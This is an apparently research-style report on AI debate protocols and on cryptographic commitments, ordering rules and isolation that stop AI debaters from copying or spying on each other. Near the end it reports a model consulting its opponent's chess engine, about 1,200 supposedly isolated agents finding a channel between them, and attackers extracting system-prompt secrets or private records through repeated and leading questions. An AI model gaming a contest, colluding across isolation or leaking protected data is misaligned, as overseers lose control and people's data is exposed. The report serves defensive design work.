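They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The honest debater says that the number has smaller prime factors and supports this with a test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably say which, it could use that ability to factor the number.

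Questioning a saved copy doesn't help here. The copy can't give the factors either, and it can repeat both claims without contradicting itself. The argument is clear and consistent, so there is no change of meaning to expose.

A dishonest debater can build similar arguments in ordinary logic. To defend a false claim F, it picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can then split each claim the same way, using new uncertain statements. After 20 rounds, there are 1,048,576 claims and only one is false, so an opponent who picks a claim at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

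The problem also appeared in the physics debates. Barnes tried arguing both sides of a question about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where the mistake was.

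The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped some honest arguments about the physics puzzles and reached around 30 claims before expanding half of the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to reach the right verdict on one of the smallest claims. A dishonest argument with a single hidden mistake looks almost the same as an honest one with none.

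The theoretical results for PSPACE and NEXP avoid this difficulty by giving debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. These conclusions have proofs short enough to write out in full and check quickly using random choices.

A reader suggested accepting that limit and having both debaters write out their whole arguments before the debate. Each could then quote any contradiction or unsupported step in the other's text. The reply was that debate would probably work much like this in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. For those arguments, a written statement can largely replace a saved copy, because it commits a debater to a meaning before the opponent attacks.

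### What later protocols do about it

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem alone. For a calculation of T steps, it needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, even if its opponent has unlimited power. The judge needs to consult human judgement only a fixed number of times, however long the calculation is. However, the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that a person could, with enough time, check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is restrictive because an AI system may reach an answer in a few steps of its own, but the version a person could judge may be too long for the system to produce.

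Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the need for the honest side to locate the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover chooses which claim to examine next, and gets a higher reward for choosing one whose estimate is badly wrong. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can express equal doubt about both claims without knowing which is false. The prover doesn't know either, so it can't reliably exploit the estimate.

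To protect honest provers, the protocol requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. An argument that depends on every one of a million steps isn't stable, but one that needs only most papers in a field to support its conclusion, as in the earlier spot-check example, can be.

It is still unclear whether models can learn to play this game. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long reading passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the provers' average rewards remained near zero or negative. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training teaches, but their smallest prover barely changed from the original model during training. The experiment also used short debates and never tested obfuscated arguments.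 It shows that the protocol is hard to train at small scale, but is little evidence of how well it would work with capable models.

Prover-estimator debate also drops the original method's counterarguments, and with them cross-examination. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as open problems whether a protocol could restore both without bringing back obfuscated arguments, and whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could help. The estimator currently needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a good estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time.

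## Cryptographic commitments: sealing an argument and opening it later

In the debates described so far, an operator holds back each speech until the other debater has written its own, and everyone else has to trust the operator to do this. A commitment scheme lets the debaters and outside observers check part of this themselves. Each debater first publishes a short string calculated from its argument. Later it reveals the argument, and anyone can test whether the argument matches the string.

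### Hiding and binding

A commitment scheme has a function that takes a message m and a random string r and produces a commitment C = commit(r, m). To open the commitment, Alice reveals r and m, and Bob recalculates C. Damgård and Nielsen (2008), in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, give exact definitions of hiding and binding, which amount to the following:

- Hiding: for any two messages, a program that receives a commitment to one of them, picked at random, can guess which one it contains with a probability only negligibly above one half.
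- Binding: a program has only a negligible chance of finding one commitment C and two openings, (r, m) and (r′, m′), that both fit C but contain different messages.

A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the random strings and keys get longer. A property is computational if it holds against programs limited to polynomial time, and unconditional if it holds against unlimited computing power. Damgård and Nielsen warn that a problem can be hard in this asymptotic sense and still be easy at the sizes a real system uses, so designers also need concrete estimates.

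No scheme in which two parties only exchange digital messages can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. Suppose Alice seals "yes" and the hiding is unconditional. Then some random string must turn "no" into the same commitment. Otherwise Bob, with unlimited time, could try every string with "no", find that none fits, and conclude that she sealed "yes". But Alice, with unlimited time, could find the string that works for "no" and open her commitment that way. At least one of the two properties must therefore depend on a problem that is hard, but not impossible, to solve.

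### Building a commitment from a hash function

A hash function H turns an input of any length into a fixed-length output, often 256 bits, that looks random. For a debate, Alice can publish

C = H(random string, debate identifier, agent name, argument)

and open it later by revealing the four inputs.

The random string stops Bob from working out Alice's answer by guessing. If Alice publishes just H("yes"), Bob can calculate H("yes") and H("no") and see which one matches. Adding the debate identifier and Alice's name doesn't help, because he knows both. With a secret random string, he has to guess the string as well as the answer. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) proves, for an idealised hash function, that the probability of finding the right string is at most the number of guesses divided by the number of possible strings. If Bob had made a trillion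 guesses a second since the Big Bang, his chance of finding a 256-bit string would be below one in 10⁴⁷.

Long arguments need the random string too, because Bob may be able to predict Alice's speech word for word with a copy of her model. If Alice hashed only the speech, he could confirm his prediction by hashing it and comparing the results. The random string prevents this check, although Bob can still predict the speech.

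Alice also needs a new string for each commitment. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper about a network that pays for AI services, points out that without one, an agent that repeats a message also repeats its commitment. An observer who keeps old commitments can then recognise the repeat. The debate software should draw the string from the computer's secure random number generator, since characters made up by a language model are likely to be more predictable.

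A less obvious mistake is to join the inputs without separators. If the identifier is a debate number followed by a round number, round 12 of debate 1 and round 2 of debate 11 both become "112", so the same commitment fits two different openings. Fixed-length fields prevent this.

*Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) attributes the binding property of a hash commitment to collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Alice would need such a pair to switch from clause 12 to clause 20 after committing. She could write both arguments beforehand and vary their random strings until a hash of one matched a hash of the other, but with a good 256-bit function this would take about 2¹²⁸ (3 × 10³⁸) attempts.

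Hiding needs a stronger assumption than collision resistance: the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a table of random outputs. For example, if someone attached the first letter of the argument to the output of a collision-resistant hash function, collisions would be as hard to find as before, but every commitment would reveal whether the argument began with "yes" or "no".

### Pedersen commitments and their assumptions

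By contrast, a Pedersen commitment is unconditionally hiding but only computationally binding. The commitment C is the remainder when gᵐhʳ is divided by a large prime, where g and h are public numbers. In a toy version with the prime 23, g = 2 and h = 3, the remainders of the powers of 2 and 3 repeat every 11 steps.

Alice encodes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. She seals "yes" with r = 5. 2¹ × 3⁵ = 486, which leaves a remainder of 3, so C = 3. But 2⁰ × 3¹ is also 3, so the same commitment fits "no" with r = 1. Every commitment fits each answer with exactly one value of r, and Alice picks r at random. Bob therefore learns nothing about her answer from C, however powerful his computer is.

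If Alice knew both openings, she could work out the secret relation between g and h. Dividing the difference in the answers (1 − 0) by the difference in the random numbers (1 − 5), modulo 11, gives 8, and 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23, which is h. Opening a commitment in two ways is therefore as hard as finding this exponent, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. This is easy with the prime 23, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to do it at the sizes used in practice. Anyone who already knows the exponent can open any commitment as anything, so the rules must not let Alice choose h.

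The table compares these two schemes with one that Damgård and Nielsen describe, in which a debater uses its own RSA key to encrypt a random number whose last binary digit is the answer.

| Scheme | Hiding depends on | Binding depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The function behaving like a random table | Nobody finding collisions |
| Pedersen | Nothing (unconditional) | Discrete logarithms being hard |
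| RSA encryption | RSA being hard to reverse | Nothing (unconditional) |

Most debates gain little from unconditional hiding because the argument stays secret for only a few minutes, though it would matter for arguments that a debater never opens. *A Sealed-bid Auction with Fund Binding* (2022) prefers hashing to unconditional hiding for auction bids because hashing is faster.

The cryptographic findings of late 2026 mostly concern problems other than commitments. Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems, which underlie several schemes meant to resist quantum computers. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026) judged that the attack doesn't break the US standards but expects the attack to improve. Google DeepMind's agents found two weaknesses in old 1024-bit RSA keys,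 according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026). The RSA scheme in the table would be a poor choice with keys of that size. Hash and Pedersen commitments depend on neither lattices nor RSA.

The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that there are also unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. Without the details, outsiders can't be certain which assumptions these discoveries affect, so a debate system should record which hash function it used and be able to replace it.

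### A sealed round of the contract debate

Suppose two companies disagree about whether the software contract can end early, and each runs its own debater. A sealed opening round could go like this:

1. The operator publishes the question, the debate identifier and two deadlines, noon for sealing and 12:05 for opening.
2. Alice writes "Yes. Clause 12 lets the customer leave after two missed quarters." Her software draws a random string, hashes it with the other inputs and sends in the result.
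3. Bob writes "No. Schedule 4 excludes planned maintenance, so the supplier met its summer target." His software does the same.
4. At noon the operator publishes both hashes and accepts no more. Each is a string of 64 characters that tells the judge and the other debater nothing about the argument.
5. Both debaters reveal their inputs. Anyone can recalculate the hashes and confirm that neither argument changed after noon.
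6. The judge reads both openings, and the debaters take turns replying. Alice produces the amendment that deleted the maintenance exception.

If Bob now switches to late notice, the judge can see that his opening relied on something else. But the seal fixes only his words, so he can still change what he means by "planned maintenance". Questioning a saved copy addresses this problem.

*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) uses game theory to show when a calculation like this can replace a physical envelope. It takes a game with a sealed envelope and uses commitments instead. If a player with limited computing power behaved differently because of the change, someone could use that player to break the commitment scheme.

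Sometimes only one side needs to seal its argument. *A system for the simulation of simultaneous moves between two noncolocational players* (2007) describes a way to play rock-paper-scissors by post. Alice sends her move in a sealed envelope, Bob signs the envelope and adds his own move openly, and then Alice's envelope is opened. Neither player knows the other's move when choosing. In a debate, Alice could seal her opening argument, Bob could publish his in plain text, and Alice could then reveal hers. This saves a step, but Alice can read Bob's argument before she decides whether to reveal her own.

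### Copying a sealed answer

Bob can sometimes exploit a sealed answer without being able to read it. In *Mutually Independent Commitments*, Liskov, Lysyanskaya and colleagues describe a sale in which Alice seals her lowest price and Bob seals his highest offer. Bob can submit a copy of Alice's commitment as his own, wait for her to open hers, and then repeat her opening, so that his offer equals her lowest price.

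Copying can help a debater too. In the version of Kovařík and Carey's feature debate where the first speaker gains by matching the second speaker's answer, the first speaker could do so by copying the sealed answer, even without learning what it was.

Including the agent's name in the hash stops plain copying. If Bob submits Alice's commitment, the only opening he can give contains the name "Alice", and the judge rejects it. The debate identifier likewise stops him from reusing a commitment from an earlier debate.

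Pedersen commitments are harder to protect because Bob can disguise the copy. He multiplies Alice's commitment by h raised to a random power s, which gives a new commitment to the same answer that looks unrelated to hers. When she reveals r, he reveals r + s. He can also commit to the opposite answer. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, he does this by dividing g by Alice's commitment. So Bob can make sure he agrees or disagrees with her while her answer is still secret.

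A scheme that rules this out is non-malleable, meaning that nobody who sees a sealed message can produce a different one with related contents. Dolev, Dwork and Naor introduced the idea in *Non-malleable cryptography*, with bidding for contracts as one application. A hash that behaves like a random table is non-malleable because changing any input gives an unrelated output.

Liskov and colleagues found a cheaper remedy for two players, which needs only the right order:

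1. Alice commits.
2. Bob commits.
3. Bob opens.
4. Alice opens.

Bob has to open his commitment while Alice's is still sealed, so he can't use her opening to produce his own. Alice committed first, so she had nothing to copy. Bob can still submit a disguised copy of Alice's commitment, but he then can't open it. For cases where that matters, Liskov and colleagues give stronger protocols, including a seven-round one that guarantees each player knows what it has sealed.

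### Sealing several arguments and opening one

Binding applies to each commitment separately, so Bob can get around it by making several. He seals the maintenance story and the late-notice story, waits until Alice opens her argument, and then opens whichever story she seems less prepared for.

In the earlier example, Alice had prepared rebuttals to seven of eight possible lies. If her opponent sealed all eight lies and her opening showed which rebuttal she lacked, his chance of winning would rise from 12.5% to 100%, just as it would if her preparation had leaked.

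The rules therefore have to limit each agent to one commitment per round and require the complete list to be published before anyone opens a commitment. If Bob produces a commitment afterwards from his own files, it shows that he wrote the argument in time, but not that it was the only one he committed to. He may have seven others that he hasn't disclosed.

This also requires knowing who the agents are. If anyone can join under a new name, one company could enter eight agents and withdraw seven. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), a design for having several parties score a language model, requires each evaluator to pay a deposit, which makes extra identities expensive. A debate between two known companies needs only one registered signing key for each side.

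### Refusing to open

A debater can also refuse to open its commitment. Suppose Bob opens last, sees that Alice has the amendment, and reports a technical fault. If the rules require a restart, he gets another attempt without penalty. In the game with two lies and one rebuttal, one restart raises Bob's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. With unlimited restarts, he is almost certain to win.

This has happened on Bittensor, the network in Opentensor's paper, where validators score AI services. In Opentensor's 2024 design, a validator that didn't open its sealed scores kept its scores from the previous round. According to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, earlier versions let validators wait until others had opened their scores, then open their own only if that would improve their standing.

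The simplest remedy is a rule that a debater forfeits if it doesn't open its commitment by the deadline. Losing is already the worst result in a zero-sum debate, so Bob can't gain by refusing.

The same reasoning applies when two agents need a random draw, for instance to decide who speaks last. Damgård and Nielsen describe Manuel Blum's method for tossing a coin by telephone. Alice seals a random bit, Bob announces a random bit, and Alice opens hers. If the bits match, the result is heads; otherwise it is tails. Neither can control the result as long as both finish, but Alice learns it first and can hang up if she dislikes it. She has no reason to hang up if doing so gives Bob the last word.

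Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018) call this weak fairness in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*. A cheat can still bias the toss, but only against itself. Under strong fairness, a cheat couldn't bias it at all. Cleve showed in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that two parties can't achieve this by exchanging messages, because in every protocol one side learns something about the result before the other and can stop at that point.

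More rounds reduce the advantage but never remove it. In *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, Beimel, Omri and Orlov state Cleve's bound as a bias of at least the order of 1/r in any protocol with r rounds. For more than two decades, the best known protocols reduced the bias only to about 1/√r. At that rate, going from 100 rounds to 10,000 makes the bias only ten times smaller, so a forfeit is usually a better choice than adding rounds.

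Forfeits have two drawbacks in debate. A debater whose server crashes loses just like one that cheats, which gives its opponent a reason to cause the crash. And a debater that expects to lose anyway gains nothing by opening its commitment, so a failed lie may never reach the judge or the training record. Penalizing refusal more than losing would help with the second problem but make the first one worse.

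Alternatively, the sealed argument can be made possible to open without the debater. *Timed Commitments*, by Boneh and Naor, adds a forced opening, which lets the receiver recover the sealed message without the sender's help by doing a long calculation. A common way to build this kind of calculation, called a time-lock puzzle, is to start with a number and square it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using many computers at once doesn't speed it up much. The sender knows the factors of n and can take a shortcut to the final result, which serves as the key to the message.

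At a million squarings a second, a one-hour lock takes 3.6 billion squarings. If Bob's machine is 20 times faster, he opens it in three minutes, so the sealing deadline must come well before the fastest plausible machine could open the lock. The method also fails if anyone can factor n, so it can't use old 1024-bit keys.

Bittensor now avoids both the waiting and the refusals by using Drand, a network of independent organisations that publishes a new value at fixed times. Validators' software encrypts their scores so that the key becomes available only with a chosen future value, and the blockchain then decrypts all the scores automatically. A group of the organisations has to cooperate to produce each value, so if enough of them conspired they could read the scores early, and if too many went offline the scores would stay encrypted. In a debate, this method would prevent Alice or Bob from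 holding back an argument after reading the other's.

### What length and timing reveal

A hash has the same length whether the argument is one word or ten pages. Encryption usually doesn't hide length, so a debate that uses time-lock puzzles or Drand can reveal how long an argument is. If the clause 12 argument takes 60 words and the one about late notice takes 200, Bob can make a good guess from the file size about which one was sealed. Padding every argument to the maximum length before sealing it prevents this.

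Timing is harder to hide. A commitment that arrives after two seconds rather than at the last moment suggests that the debater found its argument easily. Opentensor lists when to submit as an open problem for validators, who give information to their opponents if they submit early and may miss the deadline if they submit late. The operator can remove most of the signal by collecting the commitments privately and publishing them together, as in the sealed round above.

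These are weak hints, but as in matching pennies, weak hints add up when the same agents meet many times.

When debaters post commitments to a public blockchain, whoever runs the computers that assemble its blocks can choose which messages go in and in what order, and may profit from that choice. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* uses such profits to illustrate security problems that cooperating AI agents could face. In a debate where a late commitment means a forfeit, a block assembler could make Alice lose by delaying her commitment past the noon deadline.

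### Proving that a sealed argument obeys a rule

Before a sealed argument is opened, a zero-knowledge proof can show the judge that the argument obeys a rule, without revealing anything else about it.

Suppose Alice sealed her answer before the debate and seals it again before the closing speeches, and the rules forbid her to change it. The toy Pedersen scheme shows how she can prove that both commitments contain the same answer. The first is the earlier commitment to "yes" with r = 5, which is 3. The second is a commitment to "yes" with r = 2, which is 2 × 3² = 18. Dividing the first by the second, in arithmetic with remainders, gives D = 4. If the answers are the same, they cancel out, and D is a power of h alone. Here it is h³, because 5 − 2 = 3. Alice then proves that she knows this exponent:

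1. She picks a random number, say 4, and sends T = h⁴, which is 12.
2. The judge sends a random challenge c, say 2.
3. She replies with s = 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.
4. The judge checks that hˢ equals T × Dᶜ. Both are 8.

If the two answers differed, D would also contain a power of g, and Alice wouldn't know how to write D as a power of h. She could prepare a T that worked for one value of c, but making it work for two would require solving the discrete logarithm problem. In the toy version she would succeed one time in 11, but with numbers of realistic size she would have essentially no chance.

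The judge learns nothing about the answer, because he could have written the same kind of record without Alice by choosing c and s first and then calculating the T that fits them. The exchange convinces him only because she had to send T before she saw c.

Similar proofs exist for any rule that a computer can check quickly, and they work for hash commitments too. Alice could prove that she knows a random string and an argument that produce her hash, that the argument has at most 250 characters, and that every quotation in it appears in the contract. Requiring such a proof would also stop Bob from submitting a disguised copy, since he couldn't prove that he knew what was in it.

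These proofs only work for rules that software can test. They can't show that the argument is honest or that clause 12 means what Alice says it means, which is for the judge to decide. They can also be slow. A system called zkLLM can prove that a particular model wrote the argument without revealing the model's weights, but *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) puts the time needed at around 15 minutes for a single run of the model.

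Often a simpler method is enough, in which Alice seals her answer, grounds and evidence in three separate commitments and opens them one at a time. The judge could then learn that both debaters say "yes" while their grounds remain sealed. The rules must require her to open all three by the end, or she will open only the ones that help her.

### Sealed scores on Bittensor

The largest use of sealing by parties that judge AI systems is probably on Bittensor. In each of its markets, called subnets, "miners" provide a service such as running a model, and validators score them. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) reports that 41% of each payout went to validators and the people who back them with deposits, and that validators earned more when their scores agreed with the consensus.

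When scores are public, this rewards copying. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that copiers waited for the others' scores, calculated a median weighted by each validator's deposits, and submitted that. Without doing any of the work, they earned more than any single honest validator, because honest validators sometimes disagree. As a result, bad miners survived longer and good new ones took longer to gain recognition.

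Sealing scores for a time forces copiers to use old ones. Opentensor tested the idea in 2024 by adding a simulated copier, with 5% of the deposits, to historical data from 30 subnets. With no delay, copying the latest consensus was profitable. With a long enough delay, the copier's return fell below that of the median validator in 20 of the 30 subnets. Delays of up to six hours produced most of the effect, and longer ones mainly slowed the scoring of new miners.

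The copier still did fairly well. Its return stayed at or above 82% of the median in every subnet, so it never had reason to give up validating. Below that level, it could have earned more by backing someone else. The data covered less than two days, and the simulation assumed that nobody else changed their behaviour.

The ten failures fit a weakness that Bittensor acknowledges. If miners' performance hardly changes, yesterday's scores are nearly as good as today's, and hiding today's achieves little. Debate has the same weakness. If Bob gives the same opening in every contract dispute, Alice can read it in the record of the previous dispute.

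Evidence from the live network is thin, and there seems to be no independent measurement of sealing's effect. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates that version to December 2024. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a company that invests customers' deposits as saying the difference in returns between copiers and other validators is "now negligible". The company has a commercial interest in the claim, and credits its own balancing system as well as the sealing. The same article predicted that sealing would become the default for new subnets, but Bittensor's documentation of August 2026 still lists it as off unless a subnet's owner enables it.

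### Sealed verdicts and the missing debate experiment

Experiments with language models suggest that sealing votes could be worthwhile. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), several models answered difficult science questions and voted on the best answer. When they could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% when they couldn't.

*POIROT* (2026) had the agents in a failed multi-agent system vote on which component had caused the failure. In a trading system, letting them read one another's self-assessments before voting cut accuracy by 49 percentage points for two of the three models tested. Unanimous votes rose from zero to 55% of cases for one of those models and 43% for the other. In a second system, agreement also rose sharply, but accuracy changed by only a few points. Copying only partly explained the drop in the trading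 system, because agents who read all the self-assessments also started listing anything unusual instead of looking for the cause. Sealing the votes wouldn't prevent this unless the agents also voted before reading the self-assessments.

Pardasani and Singh propose sealing for a different purpose, to stop a model judge from changing its score once it learns whose answer it is grading. They had seven models score answers from three models on 58 questions, once without the author's name and once with it. Some scores changed when the judges saw the name. On questions about the contest over computer chips, for example, one judge's scores for one author differed by 7 points between the two rounds.

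The evidence for this bias is weak. On the questions about politics and preferences, 2 of the 18 pairings of judge and author gave a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about one. On factual questions, 1 of 18 did. The smallest of these p-values, 0.0042, is above the 0.0028 threshold that a strict correction for 18 comparisons would set. The direction is also uncertain, because the paper's formula subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, while its text describes a positive result as a rise after naming.

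In Pardasani and Singh's protocol, the judge posts a hash of its score combined with a random string to a blockchain. The author's name is then revealed, and the judge opens the score. Without the random string, anyone could work out the score early by hashing each of the few possible scores and comparing the results with the posted hash. Pardasani and Singh built a demonstration but didn't measure whether the protocol reduces bias.

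Their protocol proves that the score came before the official naming, but not that the judge didn't know the name. Someone could have told the judge privately, or, as Pardasani and Singh point out, the judge could have recognised the author's style. Operators could also run the judge five times and seal the score they liked best. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes similar sealed scores to stop evaluators from copying one another. It relies on evaluators converging on the same score, which it concedes doesn't by itself make honest reporting their best strategy.

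No published debate experiment appears to have sealed its arguments cryptographically. Researchers rely on software to keep the turns separate. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), for example, three agents answered over five rounds, and each new round began only after all three had finished the previous one.

A laboratory that runs both debaters on its own computers can reasonably do without sealing. The same models would read the same text in the same order either way, so the verdicts should be the same, and the laboratory could still read every draft before it was sealed. Cryptography becomes worthwhile when the debaters belong to companies that don't trust each other, or when a regulator wants proof that neither side rewrote its case after seeing the other's.

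## Keeping each agent's preparation out of the other's reach

In the sealed round of the contract debate, a commitment protects Alice's argument only once she seals it, shortly before noon. If she starts work at 11:30, her notes, searches and drafts are in plain text for about half an hour. If Bob reads "the amendment deletes the exception" at 11:40, he can seal the late-notice story at 11:59 without breaking any commitment rule.

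### Shared memory, logs and tools

A language model starts each call with only its weights and the text in its input, called its context. Bob can therefore learn Alice's plan only if some program puts it in his context or gives him a tool that can fetch it. One coordinating program usually controls both routes, because it assembles each model's input and runs the model's searches. It also keeps a log.

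Toolkits for cooperating agents often give them shared memory, because teammates work faster when they can read one another's notes. A developer who builds a debate with such a toolkit may by default get a notes file or log that both debaters can search.

The coordinating program should pass on only the text that a debater has formally submitted. It can do this by copying only the field "submitted speech", which leaves everything else behind by default. If it instead copies Alice's whole record and deletes the fields named "reasoning" and "draft", and a new version of the model puts a summary of its reasoning in a field with another name, Bob will receive that summary. Message buffering controls when the submitted speech arrives.

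Shared tools can also reveal a debater's preparation. If both debaters search the contract with software that shows when each file was last opened, Bob can see that someone opened the amendment at 11:40, which may be enough for him to guess the other debater's argument. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether agents piece together a sensitive conclusion from harmless-looking fragments that several tools return. With their reasoning modes off, four models revealed such conclusions in 89% of their final answers. Each debater should therefore have its own search tool and its own read-only copy of the documents.

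Telling a model to keep a secret is less reliable than keeping the agents' preparation separate. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) of 363 models and told them never to reveal it. An AI attacker, steered by a researcher, got the code from 296 of them. A model counted as leaking if the attacker succeeded once, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would reveal the code when casually asked, but an opponent in a debate has good reason to keep trying.

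Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recommend keeping secrets out of prompts and enforcing important rules in software outside the model. For a debate, this means the coordinating program should be ordinary code. If it were a language model with both sides' notes in its context, Bob would only need to send a message that got it to reveal the other side's notes.

Some agents look for a rival's strategy unprompted. In echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, a small test from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra consulted its opponent's chess engine in 3 of 10 games. Isolation can also fail on a large scale. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate found a way to exchange messages.

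Operators can test for leaks in the coordinating program. Let v(n, s) be everything Bob's model receives when Alice's private notes are n and her submitted speech is s. The separation works if

v(n, s) = v(n′, s)

for any two sets of notes n and n′. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. To check it, the operator runs the debate twice with the same speech from Alice, once with notes about the amendment and once with notes about the delivery receipt, and compares Bob's inputs character by character. Any difference is a leak. A simpler test is to plant a random string in Alice's notes and search Bob's input for it, but this misses paraphrases and file times. Neither test covers what Bob might infer from when a message arrives.

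### What agents reveal when they talk

Debaters may need to talk before they commit their opening arguments, for instance to agree on what "downtime" means. Alice then has to tell Bob enough to settle the definition without revealing why she cares about it.

*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) measures a similar skill with a test based on a party game. A model receives a category, a list of up to 12 words and one secret word from the list. It writes a short message for two readers, both played by other AI models. The ally knows the secret word and has to pick out the message from among five decoys written by someone who didn't know it. The chameleon doesn't know the secret and has to guess it from the message. If the secret is "hat", "rabbit" is a good message, because an ally will think of a magician while a chameleon may see no connection.

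For a list of 12 words, the scores are

utility = (p − 1/6) ÷ (5/6)

leakage = (q − 1/12) ÷ (11/12)

combined score = utility × (1 − leakage)

Here p is the probability the ally assigns to the right message, and q is the probability the chameleon assigns to the secret word. Utility and leakage are both 0 for a blind guess and 1 for certainty. A leakage of 50% means the chameleon assigns the secret word a probability of 54%, compared with 8% for a blind guess.

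The table shows average results, in percent, for people, four of the nine models and a very simple strategy.

| Who wrote the message | Utility | Leakage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.5 | 75.4 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| A synonym for the category | 31.5 | 7.6 | 28.4 |

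People helped the ally about as much as the better models did but leaked far less. Seven of the nine models scored below the strategy in the last row, which ignores the secret word and just renames the category.

Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. When GPT-5.4 reasoned step by step, its utility rose to 84% but its leakage rose to 68%, so its combined score barely changed. Gemma did better when it wrote a message and then a second one that hinted at the first. This cut leakage to 26%, but utility also fell, to 63%.

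The leakage figures are approximate because an AI chameleon doesn't always guess as a person would. When Avsian and Heck asked people to play the chameleon, the models' guesses matched the most popular human guess two thirds of the time. These models are also no longer the strongest available. The biggest difference from debate is that a SNEAK player has to hint at its secret, whereas Alice doesn't have to say anything about her case until noon.

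If she does talk to Bob, a longer conversation gives her more chances to reveal her preparation by accident. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a social network with thousands of AI agents and found more privacy violations in conversations of many turns than in answers to single questions.

The way Bob words a question can matter more than how often he asks. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models invented personal records and told them to reveal each record only to its owner. Apertus 70B, a Swiss open model, leaked another person's record in 4% of direct requests, but in 95% of requests that gave a wrong value and asked the model to correct it. The smaller Apertus 8B leaked in 96% of these correction requests, and models from other developers leaked in 0% to 87%. In the contract debate, Bob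 might similarly offer a wrong guess, such as "You're relying on the notice clause, aren't you?" If Alice replies, "No, clause 12," she gives away her grounds.

A refusal to answer can reveal information. When asked whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode on refused to answer in 75% of cases where the person had one and 25% of cases where the person didn't. If half the people have a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that a person has one from 50% to 75%. Similarly, a debater that refuses only the questions that come close to its plan reveals which questions those are.

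Models may be less careful with other AI agents than with people. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave four older models requests designed to extract personal data. When replying in plain text, the models leaked data in 83.3% of cases when told the recipient was a person and 94.8% when told it was an AI agent. The difference almost vanished when the models had to reply in JSON, a structured data format. The evidence that the recipient's identity causes the difference is weak. In a follow-up test, GPT-4o also became less careful with a human engineer, and the researchers couldn't distinguish this effect from that of an AI recipient. The result for Llama 3.3 didn't hold up in a controlled test.

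The simplest defence is to forbid conversation until both debaters have submitted their openings. If they have to agree on definitions first, the operator can put questions about the definitions to a fresh copy of each debater that has read the contract but not the private notes. That copy can't reveal a plan it has never seen, however cleverly the opponent words the questions. Both copies should answer the same fixed list of questions, so that neither the choice of questions nor a refusal to answer reveals anything about a debater's plan.

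### Private reasoning that escapes

A debater can reveal nothing in its speeches and still write its whole plan into its private reasoning. Models write sensitive information into their reasoning even when their instructions forbid it. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models invented user profiles and told them to use placeholders in their reasoning, such as "age" in angle brackets, instead of the real data. Each of the eight models used placeholders in at most about 5% of cases, and they wrote out real data in 19% to 78%.

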